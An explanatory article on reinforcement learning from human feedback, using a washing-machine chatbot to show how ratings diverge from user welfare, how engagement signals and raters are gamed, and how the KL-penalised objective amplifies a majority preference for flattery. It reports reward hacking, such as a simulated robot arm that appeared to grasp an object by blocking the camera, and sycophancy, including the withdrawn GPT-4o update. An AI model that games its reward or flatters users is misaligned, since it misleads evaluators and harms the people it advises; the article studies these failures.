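# Human feedback as the reward signal for AI, and how it is gamed or distorted

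## What it means to train an AI on human reactions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's reactions to its behaviour instead of a goal written by a programmer. People compare, score or approve its outputs, and training makes the kinds of behaviour they liked more frequent. The technique became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. A persistent weakness is that the training strengthens whatever earns a good reaction, including behaviour that does the person no good.

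For example, a customer who needs a washing machine opens the chat window on a retailer's website and describes her flat and her budget. The chatbot recommends a machine, she buys it, and she rates the conversation five stars out of five. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that builds up text piece by piece from probabilities of what comes next, so it could have given her a huge number of different replies, some more likely than others. Researchers call such a system the *policy* when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The customer is a *rater*, as are the paid annotators whom AI companies hire to judge responses. To train on her stars, the retailer would have to turn them into a *reward*, the number that training pushes the policy to make as high as possible. The policy produces responses, each response receives a reward, and an algorithm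 adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

A training run needs a score for every response it tries, but most customers don't leave a star rating. Developers therefore use the ratings they have to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes in a conversation and outputs a number estimating how a rater would react. They then train the policy on the reward model's scores, and customers never see most of the scored responses.

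### Recognising a good answer without a formula for it

In reinforcement learning, a programmer usually supplies the reward, such as the score in a video game. Many tasks have no such score, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to compute success from a robot's sensor readings. A rough formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the programmer wanted. Showing the robot what to do works for some tasks. People cannot demonstrate a movement for a body very unlike their own, but they can often recognise it when they see it.

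OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same research, describes a small comparison of two ways to train a simulated robot to do backflips. The researchers first spent two hours writing a reward formula with terms for backward rotation, height and speed, and it worked. The robot learned a more elegant backflip from the choices of a person who picked the better of two video clips about 900 times, in under an hour.

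Good advice about washing machines, like the backflip, is hard to specify. A programmer could reward the chatbot for staying within the budget or keeping its replies short, but a terrible recommendation could do both. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method to such "hard-to-specify problems". He adds that they arise constantly in systems people use directly, because people often cannot put their preferences into words.

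### Welfare, judgment, rating, prediction

If the retailer sincerely wants to do right by the customer, it should aim to increase her *welfare*, meaning how well her life goes over time. A washing machine can contribute to that through clean clothes, quiet nights and few repair bills, but nobody can observe these on the day of the chat. A substitute is her *considered judgment* of the advice, the verdict she would reach with the relevant facts and time to think. The retailer does not have that either. It has the *rating* she gave, and it trains the AI on the reward model's *prediction* of such ratings. Each quantity after the first is a proxy for the one before it, meaning a stand-in that is easier to measure, and the two can differ.

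A customer's considered judgment can fail to reflect her welfare even when she does everything right. Suppose the machine's drum bearings fail after four years, and another machine at the same price would have run for twelve. She could have read every published test report and still found the advice sound, because the reports did not cover year four. She may never find out about the other machine, and then her judgment will stay favourable.

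Her rating can more easily differ from her considered judgment. She gives the chatbot five stars three minutes after the chat, before the machine arrives. The chatbot was friendly and endorsed the brand she already had in mind. After an hour on a price-comparison site, she might have given it two stars. The opposite error is just as possible. If the chatbot had warned her off her favourite brand, she might have been irritated and given it three stars, even though she would have been grateful on reflection. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that people's preferences often rest on the outcomes they anticipate and on comparison with what the system could have done instead. If so, her five stars are partly a forecast, based largely on information from the chatbot. The paper's evidence is indirect. A training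 method built on this assumption scored better on mathematics problems and on datasets of human preferences, which supports the assumption more as a modelling choice than as a claim about psychology.

Paid annotators present another difficulty because they judge answers to other people's questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, acknowledges that a contractor who reads only the prompt could mistake what the user meant. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time when choosing between responses to the same prompt.

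The last step, from rating to predicted rating, goes wrong because the reward model was trained on a limited sample of conversations. If most of the five-star chats in that sample were long and warm, it may give a high score to a long, warm reply that would have exasperated this customer. Ouyang and colleagues measured this error. Their reward models picked the response a contractor preferred 72.4% of the time for contractors whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for contractors whose choices were not, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice would have. But these figures apply to the kinds of responses the contractors had been ranking, and training can lead a policy to produce other kinds.

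The assumption that the retailer means well may also be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a business using their models might want to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which its users may not want. A retailer might prefer to sell the machine with the best margin. In that case the process measures the wrong thing from the start, and better ratings would not fix it.

### Goodhart's law

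These gaps may not matter much to a retailer that only looks at its chatbot's ratings. It sees that chats about fridges average 4.1 stars and chats about washing machines 3.2, and it concludes, probably rightly, that something is wrong with the washing machines. Looking at the ratings doesn't change the chatbot's replies. Moods and website glitches raise or lower individual ratings, but they affect ratings of good and bad advice about equally, so they roughly cancel out over many chats.

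Training on the ratings changes this, and the general name for the change is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The reason is visible in a line of algebra. Write the rating as

R = Q + E,

where Q is the quality of the advice and E is everything else that moves the stars. The training algorithm receives R alone and has no means of telling the two parts apart. It favours responses with a high R, and those are disproportionately the ones where E happened to be large.

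In the mildest case, E is random. If Q and E are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a response rated ten points above average is on average only five points better in quality. Choosing by rating still improves the advice, but by half as much as the ratings suggest. The problem is worse when the policy can raise E systematically. Praising the customer's taste raises E and is much easier to learn than facts about drum bearings, so the policy will learn to do it early in training. Quality falls when whatever raises E also lowers Q, as happens if agreeing with the customer means recommending the wrong machine. Training on the ratings then makes the chatbot's advice worse, even though they were a reliable guide to quality before training.

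### From button presses to ChatGPT

In early work of this kind, a person watched the system learn and reacted to it live. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, had the system build a model of its trainer's approval and choose the actions that the model predicted would earn the most. An "agent" is any program that acts step by step in some environment. In a fuller account, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the trainer watched the agent play and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The strongest programs of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games to do so and cleared almost none by their third.

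TAMER agents sought immediate approval and ignored anything that came later. Knox and Stone defended this by arguing that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before giving feedback. This is plausible in Tetris, where the trainer sees where each piece lands. They left for future work tasks where the agent's behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results arrive late. Both problems arise when an AI gives advice on a washing machine.

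Live approval also took too much human time for the large neural networks of the following decade, which needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, reduced the need for human feedback to less than 1% of the agent's interactions. People watched two clips of one or two seconds each and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the difference in reward between two clips into the probability that a person prefers one of them. The agent trained on the reward model's output and supplied new clips for comparison. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on Atari video games were more mixed. Agents trained on human feedback outperformed those trained on the game's own score in Enduro, a driving game,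 but failed to get past the first level of Qbert. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing in the same run.

Two failures from this work match two of the gaps in the washing-machine case. In one test, the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training, which were made by a program that knew the game's true score instead of by a person. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up the same volley endlessly. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a post on the same project, explains that the agent kept exploring, so the reward model had to rate situations for which it had received no feedback, and some of those ratings were too high. The gap here was between the predicted rating and the one the program would have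 given. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy changes.

The other failure lay with the evaluators. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it appeared on video to be grasping it. A perfectly accurate reward model would not have helped, because the evaluators really did approve of what they saw. The policy didn't need any notion of deception; positions that looked like a grasp earned reward, so training made them more frequent. Once someone had noticed the trick, the researchers could fix the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

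Researchers then moved the method from robots to text, starting with summaries, and in 2022 InstructGPT applied it to general instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate and ranked sets of four to nine responses to train the reward model. The team then trained the resulting policy to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty (the KL penalty) for moving too far from its starting point. Contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Some of the improvement did not depend on taste. On tasks where the answer should contain only information the user had supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ratings evidently carry a good deal of information about quality,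 even though they can also mislead.

In the same paper, Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions. They had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspected that contractors therefore rewarded responses that hedged and that the reward model learned this preference. They had also asked contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. They knowingly trained the model toward a target that differed from their goal because they had no easy way to combine the two.

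### Beside rewards that a program can check

In early 2023, refining a language model after its initial training on text mostly meant RLHF. Lambert now calls RLHF "one component of post-training", the collective name for that refinement. He also includes instruction fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good examples, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the response, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Verifiable rewards have driven the recent gains in reasoning. Human preferences largely shape style and qualities that are hard to measure, and Lambert describes the reward learned from them as "at best a proxy objective".

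In the washing-machine chat, a program can confirm that the quoted price matches the catalogue and that the machine fits a 60-centimetre gap, but not that this was the right machine for her. Kim and colleagues say that many realistic language tasks lack reliable automatic checks, and they see a growing reliance on RLHF for that reason. They are proposing an RLHF method, so they have reason to stress the need for one, but their claim is consistent with Lambert's, since human feedback can be a smaller part of the training recipe and still cover most everyday advice.

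Less of that feedback now comes straight from people. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a shift beyond human annotation to AI-generated feedback. Lambert's book covers rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt that an AI judge applies to each response. An AI judge that stands in for a human rater is also predicting human reactions, and it makes its own errors. Companies can also use feedback from their products' users. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered its users.

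## Choosing which reactions to reward, and from whom

The washing-machine retailer could use reactions other than star ratings. It could pay annotators to compare pairs of replies, count the customer's thumbs-up, note whether she wrote another message, or check whether she came back to the site the following week. With her permission, it could film her face while she reads, and in six months it could ask her how her life is going. Some of these reactions are *explicit* feedback, which people give on purpose. Others are *implicit* feedback, which a system detects from what people do anyway, such as staying, leaving or frowning.

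Four projects supply most of the detail in the table below. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, uses the heart emojis that people attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) studies Chai, an app for chatting with invented characters. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed people as they watched a simulated taxi. None of the four used stated wellbeing, so that row is based on how surveys work in general.

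| Signal | Cost | Frequency | Delay | What it measures | Typical distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' pairwise comparisons | High, since each takes paid time | As many as the developer pays for | None if the annotator does the chatting, otherwise days or weeks | Which of two replies a trained outsider prefers under written guidelines | The annotator is not the user, and length or emojis can sway the choice |
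| Thumbs and hearts | Almost none | Rare: Han and colleagues found hearts on about 0.1% of messages | Seconds | Pleasure at one reply | Few people react, and they rarely reward a refusal, even a proper one |
| Continued conversation | Almost none | Every reply | Minutes: Nie and colleagues allowed ten | Whether the reply drew another message | An unsolved problem also keeps people writing |
| Return visits | Cheap to record, but a fair test ties up a group of users for weeks | Once per person per period | Days to a month | The pull of the whole product | Habit looks like value, and no single reply can take the credit |
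| Facial expression or voice | A camera or microphone, and consent | Continuous | Seconds, and sometimes ahead of the event | A momentary reaction to something | A smile can mean frustration, and its cause may be off screen |
| Stated wellbeing | A survey, and people's patience | A few times a year | Weeks to years | How people say their lives are going | Mood on the day, people who don't answer, and everything else in their lives |

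The quick signals are easy to connect to a particular reply but reveal little about the customer's welfare, and the slow ones that reveal more are hard to connect to any one reply. If she returns a week later, the retailer cannot tell which of the chatbot's twelve replies brought her back, or whether she only wanted to check the delivery date. This is why Han and colleagues found that return visits are much harder to predict from a reply than hearts are.

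They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies that got a heart on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and a ten-point rise is very large when only one message in a thousand gets a heart.

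### Rewarding longer chats

Irvine and colleagues, some of whom worked for the app's maker, Chai Research, assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it longer and come back more often. They took their labels from users' behavior because annotators are slow and expensive and, the researchers thought, would find it hard to judge how engaging a reply is.

One label, continuation, marked the last reply or replies in a chat as bad, on the theory that they had made the user leave, and all earlier ones as good. Another marked a reply as bad if the user had pressed the app's retry button to get a different one. A small reward model learned to predict these labels from the conversation so far. The chatbot, a six-billion-parameter model that the team had trained further on novels, then wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the one that the reward model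 scored highest. The scores were used only to select replies and did not change the chatbot, so this was not yet reinforcement learning.

In a 30-day test, the researchers gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models and compared them with a group whose chatbot had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average chat length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
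|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The continuation label lengthened chats the most but improved retention the least. The other two retention figures are too close to tell apart, given margins of error of about 4.5 points on each.

Chat length also changed for reasons unrelated to the text. Delaying replies by one second made chats 3% shorter, and delaying them by two seconds made them 6% shorter. Star ratings were a poor target. Chai asked for a rating on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, so the useful information was in the few low ones. A reward model that predicted four stars barely lengthened chats, while one that predicted three or more lengthened them by about 10%.

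The study has weaknesses. The team released the preprint with "X%" in place of some results, and measured nothing about users except their use of the app.

Meta later gave user behaviour a smaller role. Nie and colleagues tried five user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and found them noisy even after heavy filtering. They made trained annotators' preferences the main reward and used predicted continuation and thumbs-up only to help pick example replies for the model to imitate. The main reward still favoured engagement, because the annotators were asked to choose the more engaging reply. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long tests. The largest increases were 8.8% on a measure of how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% on a measure of how much they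 used them when they did.

### Learning from faces

Cui and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a task from the facial reactions of people who had not been asked to teach it. Seventeen people each watched three rounds of Robotaxi, a game in which a bus moves around a grid. The bus earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the score, so the researchers knew what the viewers wanted to happen and could match each moment of video to a reward. Software extracted head movements and facial muscle activity from the video, and a neural network learned to predict from these alone which of the three events the viewer had just seen.

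The main test was to rank the three events from best to worst. The researchers scored each ranking with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the correct order, about 0 for guessing and −1 for the reverse. Six researchers first tried the ranking by eye, with the objects on screen disguised. They averaged 0.21; the best reached 0.57, and one did worse than guessing. The network beat guessing on rounds held back from training. In a live trial with ten new viewers, the program updated its estimates about the three objects from the viewers' faces and steered the bus accordingly. The bus outscored random driving in nine of the ten sessions. The network also transferred to people watching a robot sort cans for recycling. Its ranking of eight attempts, pooled over 14 viewers, had a tau of 0.70.

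These viewers sat in a quiet room with money at stake and nothing else to look at, but a customer reading about washing machines at home may frown at something unrelated, such as a misbehaving dog. Cui and colleagues list this problem and others. Reactions can lag behind an event or anticipate it, and people who know that a system is monitoring them can fake their expressions. They also warn that someone could use the method without consent, for instance to make political messages more persuasive.

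Some later work uses brain signals instead of facial reactions. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used decoded neural signals as the reward for a simulated robot arm that moved objects around obstacles. The arm did about as well as one trained on a detailed reward, and much better than one rewarded only rarely.

### Why people may spend longer on what they value less

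The Chai study assumed that people stay with what they like. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model in which this assumption misleads even a company that only wants its users to be happy. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

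The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Four quantities matter:

- v, the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested;
- W, the value of spending the same time on something else;
- q, the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more;
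- p, the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

The expected number of items in a visit is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected net value of the visit is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The fraction 1/(1 − q) is the average number of items before the reflective self has had enough, and each brings a net gain of v − W. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the average number of items that follow because the impulsive self keeps going. Each of those is a loss of W, since the user gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. If S would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and does not open the app.

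Suppose someone watches short videos while her washing is on. Let v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so she has had enough after an average of five videos.

| Chance that a video hooks her (p) | Videos per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.9 she would watch 14 videos at a net value of −4, so she stays away, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". A company that records only viewing time sees it climb from five videos to nine and then fall to zero. If the company had instead kept p at 0 and made its videos interesting enough to hold her interest for nine of them, she would also have watched nine, but the visit would have been worth 9 to her instead of 1. The company cannot tell these two cases apart from viewing time alone.

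In this model, if the catchier videos are also better, viewing time and value can rise together for a while before they diverge.

The model is theoretical, and its conclusions depend heavily on two assumptions. It assumes the reflective self is right about what is good for the user, but someone who enjoys spending an evening on videos might disagree. It also assumes users correctly predict how a visit will turn out. A loyal user who underestimates the pull of the videos could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

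Still, the model offers one way to read the Chai results. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to begin a visit, and the impulsive self can only prolong it. Rewarding continuation increased the length of chats more than it increased return visits, while avoiding replies that users had rejected increased return visits more than length. On this reading, return visits are the better signal, but they show only that S is above zero, not how far above, and habit would also produce them.

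### How far annotators agree, and who they are

A company that distrusts behavioural signals can go back to asking people for their judgment. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, but that rate doesn't show whether their disagreements came from error or taste. If every comparison had a right answer and each contractor independently found it with probability a, two contractors would agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and 73% agreement would put a at about 84%. But contractors who made no mistakes and had different tastes could also agree 73% of the time.

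Nie and colleagues tested how much disagreement between annotators matters for training. Three annotators judged each pair of replies. The researchers trained one reward model only on the pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one annotator's choice picked at random. Both models predicted about 71% of unanimous choices, compared with 67% before training. When tested on single random choices instead, they showed almost no improvement. So a developer can train on noisy judgments fairly safely, but needs cleaner ones to find out whether the training worked. However, testing only on unanimous choices leaves out every case where tastes differ. The researchers also caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement than judgments of what is engaging.

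Reward models also went out of date. The team trained one on comparisons up to September 2024, and it did no better than chance on live-chat comparisons from the next three batches, the last of which was from December. The researchers attributed this to how changeable live conversation is.

Raters are rarely representative of a product's users. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that their reward model favoured English replies even when the user wrote in Hindi. After they added comparisons to correct this, along with other training examples, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. They do not trace the bias to their annotators, but raters who can't read Hindi would probably have missed it. Users' own reactions are also uneven across types of chat.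 The hearts that Han and colleagues collected were concentrated in chats about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, so someone who uses the chatbot to fix spreadsheets has little influence on a reward model trained on hearts.

Instructions change what annotators reward, as InstructGPT's hedging showed. When emoji use jumped in two versions of Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues reduced it by revising the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data at the same time, so it is unclear how much the guidelines contributed.

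Time pressure probably leads annotators to favour whatever they can see at a glance. Someone paid a fixed amount per comparison can earn more per hour by skimming, and can see without reading that one reply is longer or has more emojis. The Meta team filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or emoji count, so that the reward model would not learn to score replies higher just for those features. This helps whether annotators favour the features because they are rushed or because they like them.

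### Raters with aims of their own

All of this assumes that raters are trying to answer the question, but some just want to finish. Random clicking does limited harm. If 80% of attentive raters prefer reply A and one rater in ten clicks at random, A still gets 77% of the votes. Careless habits do more damage. Developers can shuffle the order of the replies to cancel the effect of a rater who always picks the one on the left, but shuffling doesn't help with a rater who always picks the longer one.

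Some workers may have another AI do the job. Meta's annotators sometimes had to rewrite poor replies, and anyone given such a task could paste it into a chatbot. They could also paste in two replies and copy the chatbot's choice of the better one. The developer would then be paying for human judgment but unknowingly training on a chatbot's preferences.

Other raters care a lot about the result. A customer who finds the retailer's chatbot mediocre and badly wants it to change has a reason to give one star instead of an honest three, because one star moves the average further. A manufacturer could even have its staff mark down every reply that recommends a rival's machine.

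Rare signals are the most exposed to this. If users leave one heart per thousand messages, an account that leaves a thousand hearts adds as many as a million ordinary messages would. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial. They left such examples in their training data and relied on a separate safety reward to offset the effect.

### How a public vote became distorted

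Even when every voter is honest, ratings can mislead if companies can choose which of their models' results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into scores, and the resulting ranking is influential in the industry. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that the organisers had let a few companies test several unreleased variants in private and publish only the score they liked best. They counted 27 variants from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4.

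Picking the best of several scores partly rewards luck. The researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap was within the margin of error of about 20 points either way, yet a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different variants scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. These live tests are better evidence than the paper's simulations, which give inconsistent results. In one passage ten variants add about 100 points, and in another twenty variants add about 50.

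Companies also gain by learning what Arena voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable parameters received a combined 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, the team trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from the Arena. Another AI then compared each version's replies to Arena prompts with those of the same rival model. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the 30% version 42.7%, and the 70% version 49.9%. The versions with Arena data did slightly worse on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Part of the gain would still be a real improvement for a business whose customers resemble Arena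 voters.

Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they disclose this. They mainly propose publishing every score, including those of private variants, and capping the number of variants a company can test at once. The retailer could have the same problem even without competitors. If it tries ten versions of its chatbot and keeps the one with the highest ratings, that version's ratings will probably drop afterwards.

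### Checking, weighting and paying raters

The simplest defence is to give the same comparison to several people and look for raters who often disagree with the rest. This catches random clicking, but it multiplies the cost and misses any fault that raters share, as when two annotators agree because they consulted the same chatbot.

A developer can also give more weight to reliable raters, judging reliability by how often they agree with others or how well they do on test questions with known answers. Known answers exist mainly for questions of fact, and companies use human feedback largely for questions that have none. Scoring raters by agreement penalises unusual taste as well as carelessness. If one Hindi speaker in a pool of twenty annotators marks down English replies that the others accept, the developer will judge her unreliable. A hostile rater can also earn a good record by rating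 honestly at first, then give dishonest ratings on the replies they want to influence.

The remaining approach is to pay raters in a way that rewards honest answers. A bonus for matching other raters is not enough, because the best strategy is then to guess what most people will say. Schemes known as *peer prediction* try to correct for this. In a simple version, a rater's bonus depends on how often she matches a colleague on the same comparison, minus how often her answer to one comparison matches his answer to an unrelated one. If the order of the replies is random, someone who always clicks left matches about as often in both cases and earns nothing. An honest rater with 73% agreement on shared comparisons and 50% on unrelated ones earns a bonus proportional to 0.23. But if both raters always choose the longer reply, they match every time on shared comparisons and earn more than honest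 raters.

Customers who tap a thumbs-up for free receive none of these payments, so the retailer can do little more than limit how much each account's feedback counts. This keeps one enthusiastic customer from dominating the feedback, but it doesn't stop someone with a thousand accounts.

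## From ratings to a reward, and from the reward to behaviour

Suppose the washing-machine retailer pays annotators to compare replies. It then has to use thousands of their choices to change how its chatbot behaves. The usual procedure is to sample replies from the policy, collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, train the policy on the reward model's scores, and repeat with the new policy.

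As with InstructGPT, the starting model has already learned to imitate example answers. It writes two replies to each customer message in a training set. The replies differ because the model picks each word at random according to its probabilities. An annotator reads both and chooses one. Lambert says InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples to imitate, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for training the policy.

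One of the retailer's messages comes from a customer who already has a brand in mind. One reply flatters her taste, and the other frankly warns her that this brand's drum bearings wear out early. Of 100 annotators, 60 prefer the flattering reply and 40 the frank one.

### Fitting the reward model

The Bradley-Terry formula connects choices with scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two replies to the same message, then

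P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. With equal rewards, each reply wins half the time. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. Inverting the formula shows that a reply with a share p of the votes leads by ln(p/(1 − p)), so the flattering reply's 60% means a lead of ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

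The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of this loss over all comparisons:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Before training, the gap between the reward model's scores for two responses is zero, and the loss on each comparison is 0.69. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores higher and 2.13 if it scores lower. When 60 annotators prefer one response and 40 prefer the other, the average loss is lowest where σ(gap) = 0.6, which is a gap of 0.405. The gap in a well-fitted reward model therefore reflects how close the vote was.

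The formula makes strong assumptions about raters. It puts every reply to a message on a single scale, so if most raters prefer A to B and B to C, most must also prefer A to C. Real raters could break this rule by judging one pair on warmth and another on accuracy. The formula also treats the 60–40 split the same whether it comes from 100 people who each waver or from 60 who always enjoy flattery and 40 who can't stand it.

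It also infers how much better a reply is from how many people prefer it. Suppose 95 of 100 annotators choose a reply because the alternative has a spelling mistake. The preferred reply's lead is ln 19, or 2.94, about seven times that of the flattering reply, although the spelling mistake is harmless and the worn bearings could ruin the customer's machine. Lambert describes a partial remedy from Meta's Llama 2. Its developers used graded judgments of how much better one reply was, and trained the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two replies' scores where the preference was strong.

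Only differences in reward affect the predicted choices, so adding 10 to the score of every reply to a message changes none of them. Two terrible replies can differ in score by as much as two excellent ones, so a positive score does not show that a reply is good.

### Training the policy

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a reply y, and π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gave it. Training looks for the policy that maximises

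average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the replies the policy writes. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. β sets how heavily this movement is penalised.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kinds of replies on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from giving one high-scoring answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) illustrates the second reason with a 51–49 split in preferences. Without a penalty, the best policy gives the majority's choice every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the general result that, for any number of possible replies, the best policy without a penalty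 puts all its probability on the reply with the highest reward.

With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Each reply keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into

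β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical, so no policy can score higher than π*.

### How 60% becomes 98%

If the only possible replies are the flattering one and the frank one, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.405/β), which is 1.5^(1/β). Suppose the starting model gives each reply half the time.

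| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Share of flattering replies at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% |

At β = 1 the chatbot flatters as often as the annotators preferred flattery, but at β = 0.1 it almost always flatters, and the 40 annotators who wanted the warning have almost no influence. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this and reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. In the paper's example, 80% of raters prefer one reply, and at β = 0.1 the policy gives that reply 99.9999% of the time.

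The penalty does little to stop the model from abandoning the frank reply. Moving from an even mix to constant flattery raises the average reward by 0.20, while the KL divergence rises by only ln 2, or 0.69, which at β = 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.07. The penalty is much larger for a policy that often writes something the starting model would almost never have written, such as gibberish, so it preserves grammar better than variety.

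For the same reason, the result depends heavily on the starting model. At β = 0.1, the optimal model flatters 75% of the time if the starting model did so 5% of the time, and 37% of the time if the starting model did so 1% of the time. Training cannot raise the probability of a reply that the starting model would never give.

A developer could avoid the amplification by setting β to 1, but this would also give up most of the benefit of training. If 60% of annotators prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, a policy that is accurate 50% of the time before training reaches 60% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1.

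Amplifying the majority is useful when the minority is mistaken. Slocum and colleagues trained on a public dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite work that attributes much of this to random error. Training then acts like a majority vote that filters out the noise. Amplifying the majority does harm if the minority was right, or if the 40 annotators represent customers who want something else.

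It is hard to compare values of β across projects because the effect depends on r/β. If one reward model's scores are spread twice as widely as another's, a β of 0.1 with the first has the same effect as 0.05 with the second. Developers therefore tend to try several values and watch how far the policy moves, which Lambert describes as spending a "KL budget". A larger β reduces the risk of over-optimisation for a given distance but can require more training steps.

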